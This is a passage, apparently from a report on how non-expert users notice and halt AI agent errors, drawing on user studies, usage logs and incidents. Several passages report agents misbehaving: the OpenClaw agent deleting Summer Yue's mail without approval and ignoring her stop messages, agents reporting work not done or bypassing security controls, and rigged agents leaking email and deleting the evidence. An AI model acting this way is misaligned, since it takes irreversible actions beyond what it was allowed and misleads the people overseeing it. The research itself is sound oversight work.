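Another answer is to change what the alarm does. On the London Underground, an alarm between stations alerts the driver, who normally continues to the next platform, where staff can reach the train and passengers can leave safely. On many newer British main-line trains, the driver can stop the alarm from applying the brakes, for similar reasons. Like Toyota's fixed-position stop, this separates the request for help from the stop itself. It also lets the driver decide where to stop. That is sensible when a passenger is ill, because stopping in a tunnel would delay medical help, but it would not help if the driver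 were at fault.

Even a well-placed stop control needs a quick response. At Clapham Common station in London in May 2023, passengers who smelled burning and saw smoke set off alarms as their train was leaving. They succeeded in stopping the train, but it was only partly alongside the platform and its doors were closed. People on board did not know what was happening or whether anyone was coming to let them out, and some broke windows to escape.

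### Robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver to alert, so the passenger's request goes to the car itself. In a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, the passenger can press a "pull over" button on a screen or in the phone app. The car then looks for a suitable place and stops there. There is good reason to let the software choose the spot, because an immediate halt in a fast lane could cause a collision.

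A weakness of the design is that it relies on the car to drive to the kerb, even if the passenger pressed the button because the car is driving badly. The button is therefore not an independent stop path, which would work without the agent having to understand and carry out the order. A fully independent stop is harder to provide for a car than for an email agent, which can simply stop acting, because a moving car has to be brought to rest somewhere.

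In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a company then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. No passenger had asked it to move. The software treated pulling over as the safe response to a collision, but the car should have stayed where it was.

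Passengers can also have trouble getting a car to stop. A video that spread in January 2025 showed Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur, on his way to an Arizona airport in a Waymo car that kept circling a car park. When an employee on the company's support line told him to use his app, he asked why she could not stop the car herself. Waymo said the problem delayed him by about five minutes. The incident was minor, but a passenger who calls for help during a fault reasonably expects the person who answers to be able to stop the car.

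People outside the car have a simpler way to stop it. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The following year, two men there stood in front of a Waymo car and pestered the woman inside for her phone number while the car waited for them to move. Stopping for anyone in the car's path protects pedestrians, but it also lets a stranger hold a passenger in place. The car can't be allowed to drive at people, so the passenger needs quick help from someone outside.

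That help can run short when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo cars stood still at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo said its cars sometimes request human confirmation of what they detect at a dark signal, and that the outage had created a backlog of these requests. Stopping to request help is cautious behavior for a single unsure car, but when hundreds do it within the same hour, the number of staff limits how quickly they get answers. The same would happen at a company whose invoice agents all paused for approval on the day its bank's website failed.

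## Experiments: which signs of agent error non-experts notice

The florist can usually see only what her agent puts on the screen, such as a summary, a tidied folder or a message that the job is done, whereas relatives who ring a hospital helpline can look at the patient. In several experiments since 2025, researchers have shown people faulty agent work and recorded what they noticed. Most participants worked in technology, could program or had a university degree, so the florist would probably notice less than they did.

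### Errors that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared how people handle visible failures, which produce a failed check or an error message, and silent errors, which do not. The researchers gave 36 people a coding agent and asked them to produce short Python programs for jobs such as billing members and running a waiting list for classes.

Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent error and one with a visible failure. Participants could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent. They also had to run automatic checks, and could not go on to the next task until these passed. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

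In the first round, participants fixed the silent error in 10 of 36 tasks (27.8%). They then saw how their first three programs had really performed, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%). One participant said the results made them suspect a trap. People who use an agent at work rarely get such a report, so the first-round figure probably better predicts how they would do. Even that figure may be too high, because two-thirds of the agent's programs were faulty, and users whose agent seldom fails have less reason to look closely.

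Participants with more programming skill fixed more silent errors. Beginners, who could read and write simple scripts, fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only six beginners, who made two fixes in 12 tasks, and seven advanced programmers. The study included no laypeople who, like the florist, could not read the code at all. Participants who often delegated long tasks to AI agents found no more silent errors than those who rarely did.

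Some errors were much harder to find than others. Nine of 12 participants fixed a billing program that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Only one of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged two classes when one began just as the other ended.

A layperson could have found either error without reading any code. Entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund should give a total of zero, and a receptionist knows that a class ending at ten does not clash with one starting at ten. So knowing the work might partly make up for a lack of technical skill. The experiment can't settle this, because it included no receptionists who couldn't program.

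### Why checking did not help

Participants rarely missed silent errors through simple laziness. In most tasks they did some checking of their own, but much of it could not have exposed the fault. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Tested something specific to the task | 40 |
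| Produced a result that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors by other routes, bringing the total to 28, or 39%. The largest drop is between the first two rows. Many people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some professional developers take a similar shortcut, treating test results as a guarantee that the code is correct.

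In five tasks, the participant had a result on screen that exposed the error but did not realise what it meant. In four other cases, participants recognised the error but failed to fix it. Those four cases would matter less for halting, since a user can pause an agent without knowing how to repair its work.

Participants made extra checks equally often in both rounds, but recognised the error in 31% of tasks in the first round and 54% in the second. They got better at choosing what to test and at reading the result. A general instruction to "check the agent's work" would therefore probably help the florist little. She would need to know what to check, for example whether the bank details on an invoice match those on the previous one.

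A user's own confidence would be a poor guide to whether she had fixed an agent's error. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79%) of the 43 silent errors they failed to fix. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the error and 4.12 when they had not. Learning their first-round results did not significantly improve how well their confidence matched their performance.

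Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's usual rating. Sixteen participants fixed one silent error and missed the other. Ten of them rated their checking as more thorough in the task where they succeeded, and one rated it as less thorough. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they found the error (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing it.

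### What a visible failure does

Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the visible failures. In these cases, a program might return nothing, or an empty list when it should have listed everyone who had checked in. The automatic check then failed, and a comment explained the problem.

The experiment does not give a detection rate for visible failures comparable to the 39% for silent errors, because participants had to get the checks to pass and so could not ignore a visible failure. A florist whose agent reports a failed payment may be able to close the message without acting on it. She would probably still notice it, because recognising a plain error message takes no technical skill, even if she can't tell what caused the error.

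A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) when the error came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct program came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

However, the 9.1% comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Over the whole experiment, participants fixed about two in five silent errors whether or not a visible failure had come earlier. If the short-lived effect is real, the florist might check the invoice carefully after a failed payment, find nothing wrong, and approve the next one without checking it closely.

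The researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users fit this pattern. One participant had stopped checking closely until an AI system cited a nonexistent article, which, the participant said, "snapped me out of it". Another said they checked at first, then handed over the work once the system seemed to be doing a good job.

### Pizza, recipes and aquarium tickets

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with tasks much closer to the florist's. The studies used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that shows its plan as a list of steps. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents.

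In the first study, participants ran three errands at once and could step in whenever they liked. The results combine the agent's mistakes with the participants' failure to correct them:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

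The only pizza error occurred when a participant added two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant read and believed this, but the basket held only two. The participant could have found the mistake by looking at the basket.

The aquarium task went wrong most often because the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, which happened six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people realised this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. Any participant could have told the agent where they lived if they had known it was making an assumption.

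Some people noticed a warning sign and did nothing. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this rather defeated the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that one of six recipes was missing and thought five were probably enough. The second decision may have been sensible, since a missing recipe does little harm. Counting errors can therefore overstate how often users need to halt an agent, because a result that researchers count as wrong can still be good enough for the person who asked for it.

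### A process that sounds reasonable

Participants found the agent's full record of its work long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays in their second study. Participants saw a finished task and had to decide whether the answer was correct. They could also say that they had too little information.

| Display | What it showed | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
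|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 92% |
| Citation | A written answer linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | What the answer had to satisfy, and what the agent had assumed | 65% | 100% |

With the flowchart, people tended to accept whatever answer they saw, so they did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same.

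An agent can carry out a sensible plan badly. In the recipe task, the agent usually went to the right website but did not scroll down to the examples in the appetizer section. A summary such as "opened the recipe site, searched for tuna, saved the results" would describe such a run accurately without showing that the agent had missed those examples.

The process was useful for finding a different kind of fault, a missing step. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the task required. People can evidently spot such an omission if they know the job well enough to expect the step. They have more trouble spotting a step that the agent carried out badly.

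The comparison between displays is rough. Each display came with different tasks, and each percentage for wrong answers is based on about 23 judgements. People also spent the longest on the specification, about nine minutes per wrong answer compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the citation display. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from extra effort. Eight of the 12 participants had been in the first study and already knew the system.

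### Faster, but no better at rejecting wrong answers

For the third study, the researchers built a new display that listed each requirement in the specification with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant part of the agent's record. Twelve new participants judged half their tasks with this display and half with the ordinary record. They had about five minutes per task and could check anything on the web.

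People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display, instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain came entirely from right answers, because participants rejected two of them with the ordinary record and none with the new display.

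Among participants who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence also rose with the new display, from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks were responsible. The researchers had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a tick beside it. The tick looked like the result of a check but added no independent evidence.

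With the ordinary record, participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) and 2 of 24 right ones (8%). The invented shopkeepers halted 40% of harmful runs and 5% of harmless ones. If only one answer in 100 were wrong, people with the participants' rates would be right in about 6% of their rejections, close to the shopkeepers' 7%. That would justify pausing to look again if the pause cost $5, but not if it cost $50.

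The rates are far too uncertain for exact planning. They come from technology workers who had time to do much of the task themselves, and several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

### Departures from what the user wanted

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested whether people notice when a website steers them, or an agent working for them, away from what they want. They recruited 22 adults through social media and word of mouth, a more general group than in the Microsoft studies, though all but one had a degree.

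The researchers built shopping, social media and video websites, each with one manipulative design feature, known as a dark pattern. Participants did eight tasks themselves. For another eight, they watched recordings of Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser. They could pause the recording, let it run to approve what the agent was doing, or skip the task if they disagreed. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation.

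Participants avoided ten of the 16 tricks more often when they watched the agent than when they worked alone. For four tricks the rate was the same, and for two it was lower. At first sight, this suggests that people are good at supervising agents. But the researchers had also tested Operator without a supervisor, and those results change the picture:

| Trick | People working alone avoided it | People watching the agent avoided it | Operator without a supervisor |
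|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item added to the basket | 70% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Pre-ticked box for sharing data | 33% | 80% | Stopped to ask |
| Confusingly worded box for sharing data | 45% | 82% | Stopped to ask |
| Data sharing as a condition of subscribing | 25% | 50% | Stopped to ask |
| Data sharing hidden in long terms | 20% | 33% | Stopped to ask |
| Registration form that blocks a comment | 40% | 25% | Stopped to ask |

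Operator could deal with the extra item by itself, so the 100% does not prove that every observer noticed it. The result for people working alone is better evidence. Seven in ten noticed an item in the basket that they had not ordered and removed it. One said they would have undone it immediately because they had meant to buy one item, not two.

For the other five tricks in the table, Operator stopped and handed the decision back to the user, so some of the improvement may have come from the agent drawing attention to the right moment. Each percentage is also based on about 11 people, so the drop from 40% to 25% for the registration form is a difference of one or two participants.

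People who watched the agent usually stepped in at the first unexpected thing it did, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This often helped them avoid a trick they had not identified. Someone who stops the agent because "it didn't read the terms" has not found the clause about data sharing, but still prevents the harm.

People also saw less when they supervised the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, but after going back to the website thought the bags might be too small and said they would not have bought them.

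That last case shows that people can't always catch an error just by knowing what they want. The participant knew what size of bag they wanted, but noticed the mismatch only after looking at the page again. People who asked for one item can easily spot an extra one in the basket, but it is much harder to notice that the agent passed over a better product that never appeared in the recording.

Four in five people working alone missed the clause containing the hidden terms, as did two in three of those watching the agent. Many skimmed the page for anything that stood out. Thirteen participants also said they had to guess why the agent acted as it did, which took attention away from the page. Those watching the agent saw recordings, so none of them had a live agent to halt or work of their own to lose.

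### Fluent output and less technical users

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment that comes close to testing laypeople. Its 303 participants, recruited online, each worked with an agent on three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, planning a trip or preparing a medical report. The researchers had set up the agents to produce misleading results or act against the user. About 39% of participants worked in IT or another technical field, and 89% had a degree, so even this group was more technical and better educated than the public.

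Before they started, 75% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems with AI. Afterwards, the researchers asked neutral questions, such as whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. Among participants who had seen only a general notice at the start, 8.6% answered yes or were unsure. More insistent warnings raised that to 20–25%.

Participants rated the medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet only 7.3% noticed anything wrong in it. Many said they were absorbed in finishing the task. Those who noticed something had started out trusting AI slightly less than the rest (3.68 versus 3.96 on a five-point scale).

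Technical experts did no better than general users: they noticed something in 6.8% of cases, and general users did in 9.6%. The gap is small, and the general users were also well educated, so this doesn't show that expertise is a handicap. But the result differs from that of Dissanayake and colleagues, in whose study better programmers found more errors.

The different kinds of fault may explain the difference. The silent errors in the coding experiment were mistakes in the code, which a good programmer can find by reading it. Li and colleagues tampered with what the agent read, remembered or used as a tool, and the result could look like competent work. One participant trusted the AI with the logic and checked only for simple syntax errors, and so applied real technical knowledge to the wrong part of the work.

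The 8.6% figure covers only faults that the researchers designed to be hard to see, so it does not measure how often laypeople notice agent errors in general. In one task, the agent leaked information by email and then deleted the evidence, so a participant who noticed nothing may still have been reasonably attentive. The figure also comes from questions asked after the task, so some participants may have had a passing doubt and forgotten it.

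The experiment also does not isolate the effect of persuasive writing, which would require giving people the same wrong result in a fluent version and a clumsy one and comparing how many accepted each. None of the experiments described here did this. The nearest evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose participants accepted wrong answers because the process seemed logical or the display showed supporting evidence. Fluent explanations probably mislead laypeople at least as much, since laypeople have fewer ways to test what they read, but this is an inference from results with technology workers.

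### Sorting the signs

No experiment here gave people without technical training a live agent, a working stop button and something of their own to lose. Any ranking of the signs they can use therefore combines data with inference:

| Sign | How well laypeople probably judge it | What rests on data | What rests on inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed check or error message | Well | Programmers readily identified visible failures | Laypeople would notice too, and would act when free to ignore the message |
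| Result that departs from the user's own wishes | Well, if they can see it | 70% of adults working alone removed an extra item from a basket | They would do as well when an agent does the shopping |
| Silent error | Badly | Programmers fixed 39%, and beginners 17% | Laypeople would do no better, except where they know the work well |
| Process that sounds reasonable | Badly | Technology workers gave it as a reason for accepting wrong answers | Laypeople would accept it as readily |
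| Fluent explanation | Badly | Few people noticed misleading agent output | Fluency was part of the cause |
| Cost or time overrun | Untested | Users report such failures often | Laypeople could judge them if they knew what to expect |
| Deleting, paying or sending | Untested | Experienced users expect unapproved actions to be hard to notice | Laypeople would recognise the action if they saw it in time |

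The florist already knows that a payment should go through and that she ordered one box of ribbon, so she can notice the first two signs by comparing what she sees with what she knows. To find a silent error, she first has to think of a test that would expose it. To judge a process, she would need to know how each step can go wrong.

Evidence on the untested signs comes from users' reports and ratings. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 Reddit complaints about agents and sorted them into 23 kinds of failure. They described the failures to 73 experienced users and asked how serious each kind was and how easy it would be to notice. Each participant rated five kinds, so each kind had between 14 and 17 raters.

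Agents that kept running without making progress accounted for 15% of the complaints, more than any other kind, and another 9% concerned agents that used far more money or computing power than the job justified. Of the 17 people who rated running without progress, 11 had experienced it. One Reddit user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. The complaints show that some users notice overruns, but not how many miss them, because users who miss an overrun don't complain about it.

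An overrun should be one of the easier signs for a layperson to notice, since anyone can read a clock or a price, but recognizing one requires knowing what is normal. If the florist doesn't know whether sorting 4,000 messages should take five minutes or an hour, she can't easily tell whether 40 minutes is too long. An estimate at the start would give her something to compare it with, though none of these experiments tested whether people halt an agent that exceeds its estimate.

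Errors in which an agent deletes, pays or sends something are more worrying. In ratings collected by Mittal and colleagues, people tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). The failures they rated as both serious and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and reporting work that the agent had not done. The raters were mostly software engineers and researchers judging written scenarios, so the ratings don't measure whether they would have caught these failures in practice.

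People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who had not experienced it but thought it could happen. Experience may teach users what to look for. But people can only report failures they noticed, so the experienced group leaves out anyone who encountered the failure and missed it.

The difficulty with these actions is probably noticing them at all. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that users have fewer chances to observe an agent that works through many steps in the background. Summer Yue recognised at once that her agent was deleting mail, but she was following its messages at the time. In the study by Tang and colleagues, people almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, for example before it placed an order. Neither case shows how soon a busy shopkeeper would notice a deletion or payment that the agent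 made without asking.

How soon the florist notices an error could depend on what the agent did. A bank alert might show her an unexpected payment within seconds. She might not notice a deleted folder until she needs it, or learn of a message sent in her name until a customer replies.

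## Deployed agents: when users interrupt and when stopping failed

People who use an agent for their own purposes decide for themselves when to look at its work and when to step in, whereas participants in the experiments looked closely because researchers had asked them to. The company that runs the agent can log what its users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of such interactions. Part of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running computer programs, and the rest comes from agents that customers have built on Anthropic's Claude models.

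Anthropic is studying its own product and earns money when people give that product more work, so it has an interest in finding that people do so safely. Its researchers could not read the conversations, to protect users' privacy, so they had Claude sort them into categories. Figures such as the share of interruptions made for each reason are therefore based on Claude's judgements.

### Approvals and interruptions

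The researchers divided each Claude Code session into turns, which begin when the agent starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

By default, Claude Code shows an approval prompt before each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions do this in roughly 20% of sessions, and those who have reached 750 do it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

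These two trends can go together because a veto and an interruption are both ways to object to an agent's action, but at different moments. Suppose an agent takes ten actions in a turn and the eighth is a mistake. A user who approves each action can refuse the eighth before it happens. A user with auto-approval sees no prompt, so she has to interrupt the running agent to object to the same action.

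The move to auto-approval probably doesn't explain the whole rise in interruptions. If it did, users would have to interrupt at a fixed rate of about 1% with prompts and about 21% without them, and such a large gap seems unlikely. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have better instincts for when to step in, and notes that they may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Some of the change may also come from which users stay. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them in mid-February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others from the start.

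Anthropic takes the trends as a sign that experienced users are still actively monitoring the agent, and argues against rules that would require a human to approve every action. The logs show that many experienced users have stopped approving every action, but not that their new approach catches as many mistakes. An interruption may also come after the harmful action. That is often tolerable in programming, where people can test and compare the results before releasing them. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift away from approving every action may be slower or look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

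Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a week would take about eight irreversible ones. The florist's agent would probably take more, because it sends messages and pays bills, whereas nearly half of the actions in the sample were software engineering.

People were also less involved in more complex work. Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes classified actions as having human involvement when they had none.

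### Reasons for interrupting

Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common ones were:

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
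| The user wanted to change the requirements | 5% |

Users most often interrupted to supply technical information the agent lacked, which a non-expert could rarely do because she would have to know what was missing. She is better placed to notice that the agent is slow or stuck. At least 19% of the interruptions happened because the user had enough help, wanted to take over or had changed the requirements, rather than because of a fault.

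Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. In others, it asked for test results, clearer instructions or missing passwords.

This kind of stop works even when the user isn't watching, which makes it valuable to a busy florist. But she has to be able to answer the agent's question. She can say whether an invoice is for the shop or for her flat, but she may not understand a choice between two ways of storing customer records. An agent that is confidently wrong also has no reason to ask. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

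### What usage logs leave out

Logs record when a user interrupts, but a turn the user should have stopped looks the same as one in which nothing went wrong. The logs therefore cannot show how many faults users missed, just as the Martha's Rule figures leave out patients who got worse without anyone calling. To find out, somebody would have to check the results of a sample of uninterrupted turns against what each user wanted.

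Anthropic's figures for its own staff have the same gap. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so an error that neither the employee nor Claude noticed would have counted as a success. This makes the figures weaker evidence for the natural interpretation, that a better agent needed less correction.

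Good figures on how often users accept approval prompts are scarce. jc-aiwiki, a private collection of notes on AI research, links Anthropic with an approval rate of 90%, but that number is second-hand at best. Even a reliable rate would not show whether people read the prompts. Suppose five of every 100 proposed actions are harmful. A careful user who refuses only those five accepts 95%. A user who refuses ten at random accepts only 90%, but will usually let through at least four of the harmful ones.

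### People without coding experience

Most of the activity Anthropic logs is programming, but many of the users are not programmers. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions from clues such as file names and vocabulary. It also rated how expert the user seemed at the task, from novice to expert.

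The rating covers knowledge of the subject as well as the code. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can tell the agent exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must follow and spot the case it gets wrong. So the florist might be an expert at sorting wedding orders and a novice at setting up a mail server.

In sessions that produced code, people outside software reached what Anthropic calls verified success 29% of the time, compared with 34% for software professionals. Knowledge of the task mattered more. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28–33%. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough for most purposes.

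Novices also did worse when sessions ran into trouble, such as an error message or a frustrated user. They reached at least partial success in 60% of these sessions, compared with about 80% for intermediate users and above. Novices abandoned 19% of the troubled sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5–7%. Anthropic counts a troubled session as abandoned if it failed and nobody had written any code.

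Abandoning a session is a crude but sometimes sensible way to stop an agent. If there is no code yet, there may be little to clean up, and a user who cannot tell whether the agent is making progress may be right to give up. But some of the novices probably faced faults that one good instruction would have fixed.

Novices also delegate less work per prompt. Each of their prompts typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts. Novices therefore get a chance to check the agent's work about every five actions, though they may not know what to look for.

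The success figures are less informative about undetected errors. Verified success requires a concrete sign, such as a passed test, a saved code change or the user's explicit approval, but any of these can occur despite a silent error. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people were usually confident even when they had failed to fix a silent error. The data could therefore record a success when a shopkeeper thanks the agent for a billing program that ignores refunds.

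Another problem with the expertise ratings is that Claude based them on the same conversations it used to judge the outcome. One sign it looked for was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that goes badly may make the user look less expert, which would exaggerate the link between expertise and success. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value and subject, but this cannot fully separate the user's expertise from the session's outcome.

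### How experienced developers watch their agents

Logs show that a user interrupted, but not what she was doing before that. Dhanorkar asked 17 experienced developers, in interviews held in July and August 2025, how they keep their agents under control. Twelve of them used agents every day, and 12 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. They described four kinds of oversight, each of which has some equivalent for a person who cannot program:

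| Kind of oversight | What the developers did | What the florist could do |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete | Withhold access to the bank account |
| Joint planning | Split jobs into small parts and corrected the agent's approach | Ask for one folder at a time and remove steps she dislikes |
| Watching it work | Glanced at the record and noticed unusually long runs | Notice a long run or a rising bill |
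| Review afterwards | Read the changed code and ran tests | Open the folder and check the bank balance |

The developers put most of their effort into planning before an agent started and reviewing after it finished. They rarely watched it work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. Dhanorkar thinks this is because they gave it small jobs that it finished quickly.

This is in some tension with Anthropic's view that frequent interruptions are a sign of active monitoring. Both can be true, because even experienced Claude Code users leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and people can interrupt because they happened to glance at the screen or because a run was taking too long. The interviews also cover only a few people and are older than most of the logs, so habits may have changed. Still, an interruption shows that someone looked at that moment but is weak evidence of how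 closely they had been watching before.

When the developers did find an agent going wrong, they often could not correct it mid-task. One reported having to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again because it would not get back on track even with the right information. A developer can rewrite the request because she has some idea of what was wrong with it. The florist can stop the agent just as easily, but if she repeats her request in the same words, she may get the same result.

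Reviewing an agent's work is slow, and the developers had found four shortcuts. Besides treating passed tests as proof, some judged the agent by its plan and assumed it had followed the plan. Many skimmed the results for anything odd. The developers also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

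Unfamiliar subjects were the exception for these developers but are the norm for a non-expert, who would therefore rely on the weakest shortcut most of the time. One developer partly addressed this problem by giving the same request to two agents and trusting the answer more if they agreed. A non-expert could do that too, although two agents may make the same mistake, especially if they run on the same model.

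The developers supervise agents much more closely when more is at stake. One reads and approves every line that will go into a larger system, while another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes that nobody will use. The florist can judge the stakes without technical knowledge. She might let an agent work freely on a folder of newsletters she would not miss, but watch it much more closely when it handles wedding orders.

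### The word that might have stopped Summer Yue's agent

None of these habits helps if the agent keeps working after the user tells it to stop. Summer Yue was messaging her OpenClaw agent through WhatsApp when it began clearing out her mailbox. In the screenshot that Willison describes, the agent announced a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. It later added a note to keep looping until all the old mail was gone.

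OpenClaw did have a way to stop the agent by message. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that readers told Yue afterwards about the plain "stop" the developers had built in. Before the code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the six words that ended a run were "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". A user could also type "/stop".

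The software compared each message with this list, ignoring capital letters. If the whole message matched, the software ended the run directly, without leaving the decision to the AI model. If the message contained even one extra word, it did not count as a stop command. Yue's four messages all fell into that gap:

| Sent at | Yue's message | On the old list | On the list after late February |
|---|---|---|---|
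| 6:00 | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No | No |
| 6:01 | "Do not do that" | No | Yes |
| 6:02 | "Stop don't do anything" | No | Yes |
| 6:03 | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No | Yes |

She would have had a better chance with the single word "stop". Adding "OpenClaw" made the order clearer to a human reader, but the software then treated it as an ordinary message. Even "stop" alone might not have ended a deletion already under way.

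Of the five conditions for real authority, the first to fail was a control within reach. She had a stop command on the phone in her hand, but she did not know its exact wording, and her expertise in AI safety did not help her guess it.

The new list includes two of her messages almost word for word, so her case probably prompted the change. The developers at first left out "do not do that", but added it in the release that OpenClaw (2026) describes. They also added stop words in several other languages and began to ignore punctuation at the end of a message.

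They kept the rule that the whole message must match. There is a reason for this, since a florist who writes "stop sending the newsletter to old customers" is giving the agent a task and does not want it to halt. But people might naturally shout "stop deleting the wedding orders!" at an agent, and that is not on the list of stop commands either. OpenClaw's *FAQ* explains that, by default, OpenClaw passes any other message that arrives during a run to the agent as guidance at the next opportunity.

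To stop a program that the agent has started in the background, the FAQ tells users to send a further command asking the agent to kill it, and to include the program's session identifier. A non-expert is unlikely to know that such a program is running, let alone its identifier.

An agent with an easy stop command also needs to check who is giving it. GitLab's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), a security notice from March, reports that people without permission to command an OpenClaw agent could trigger its stop phrases. If the florist's customers could message her agent, one of them could have halted it halfway through paying her suppliers. This is less dangerous than an agent that will not stop, but it could become a nuisance if someone did it every day.

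It is less clear how much mail Yue lost. Landymore's *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* reports that when she later asked the agent, it replied that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without her approval. The AI Incident Database describes only an attempt to delete them. Archived messages remain in the account, and mail services usually keep trashed ones for a while, so she could probably have recovered much of the mail if she acted soon enough.

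Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of good results on her test mailbox had made her overconfident. The agent apologised and saved her instruction to a file that is kept when the software shortens its record of the conversation. The instruction is now harder to lose, but it still works only if the agent follows it.

### A database deleted during a freeze

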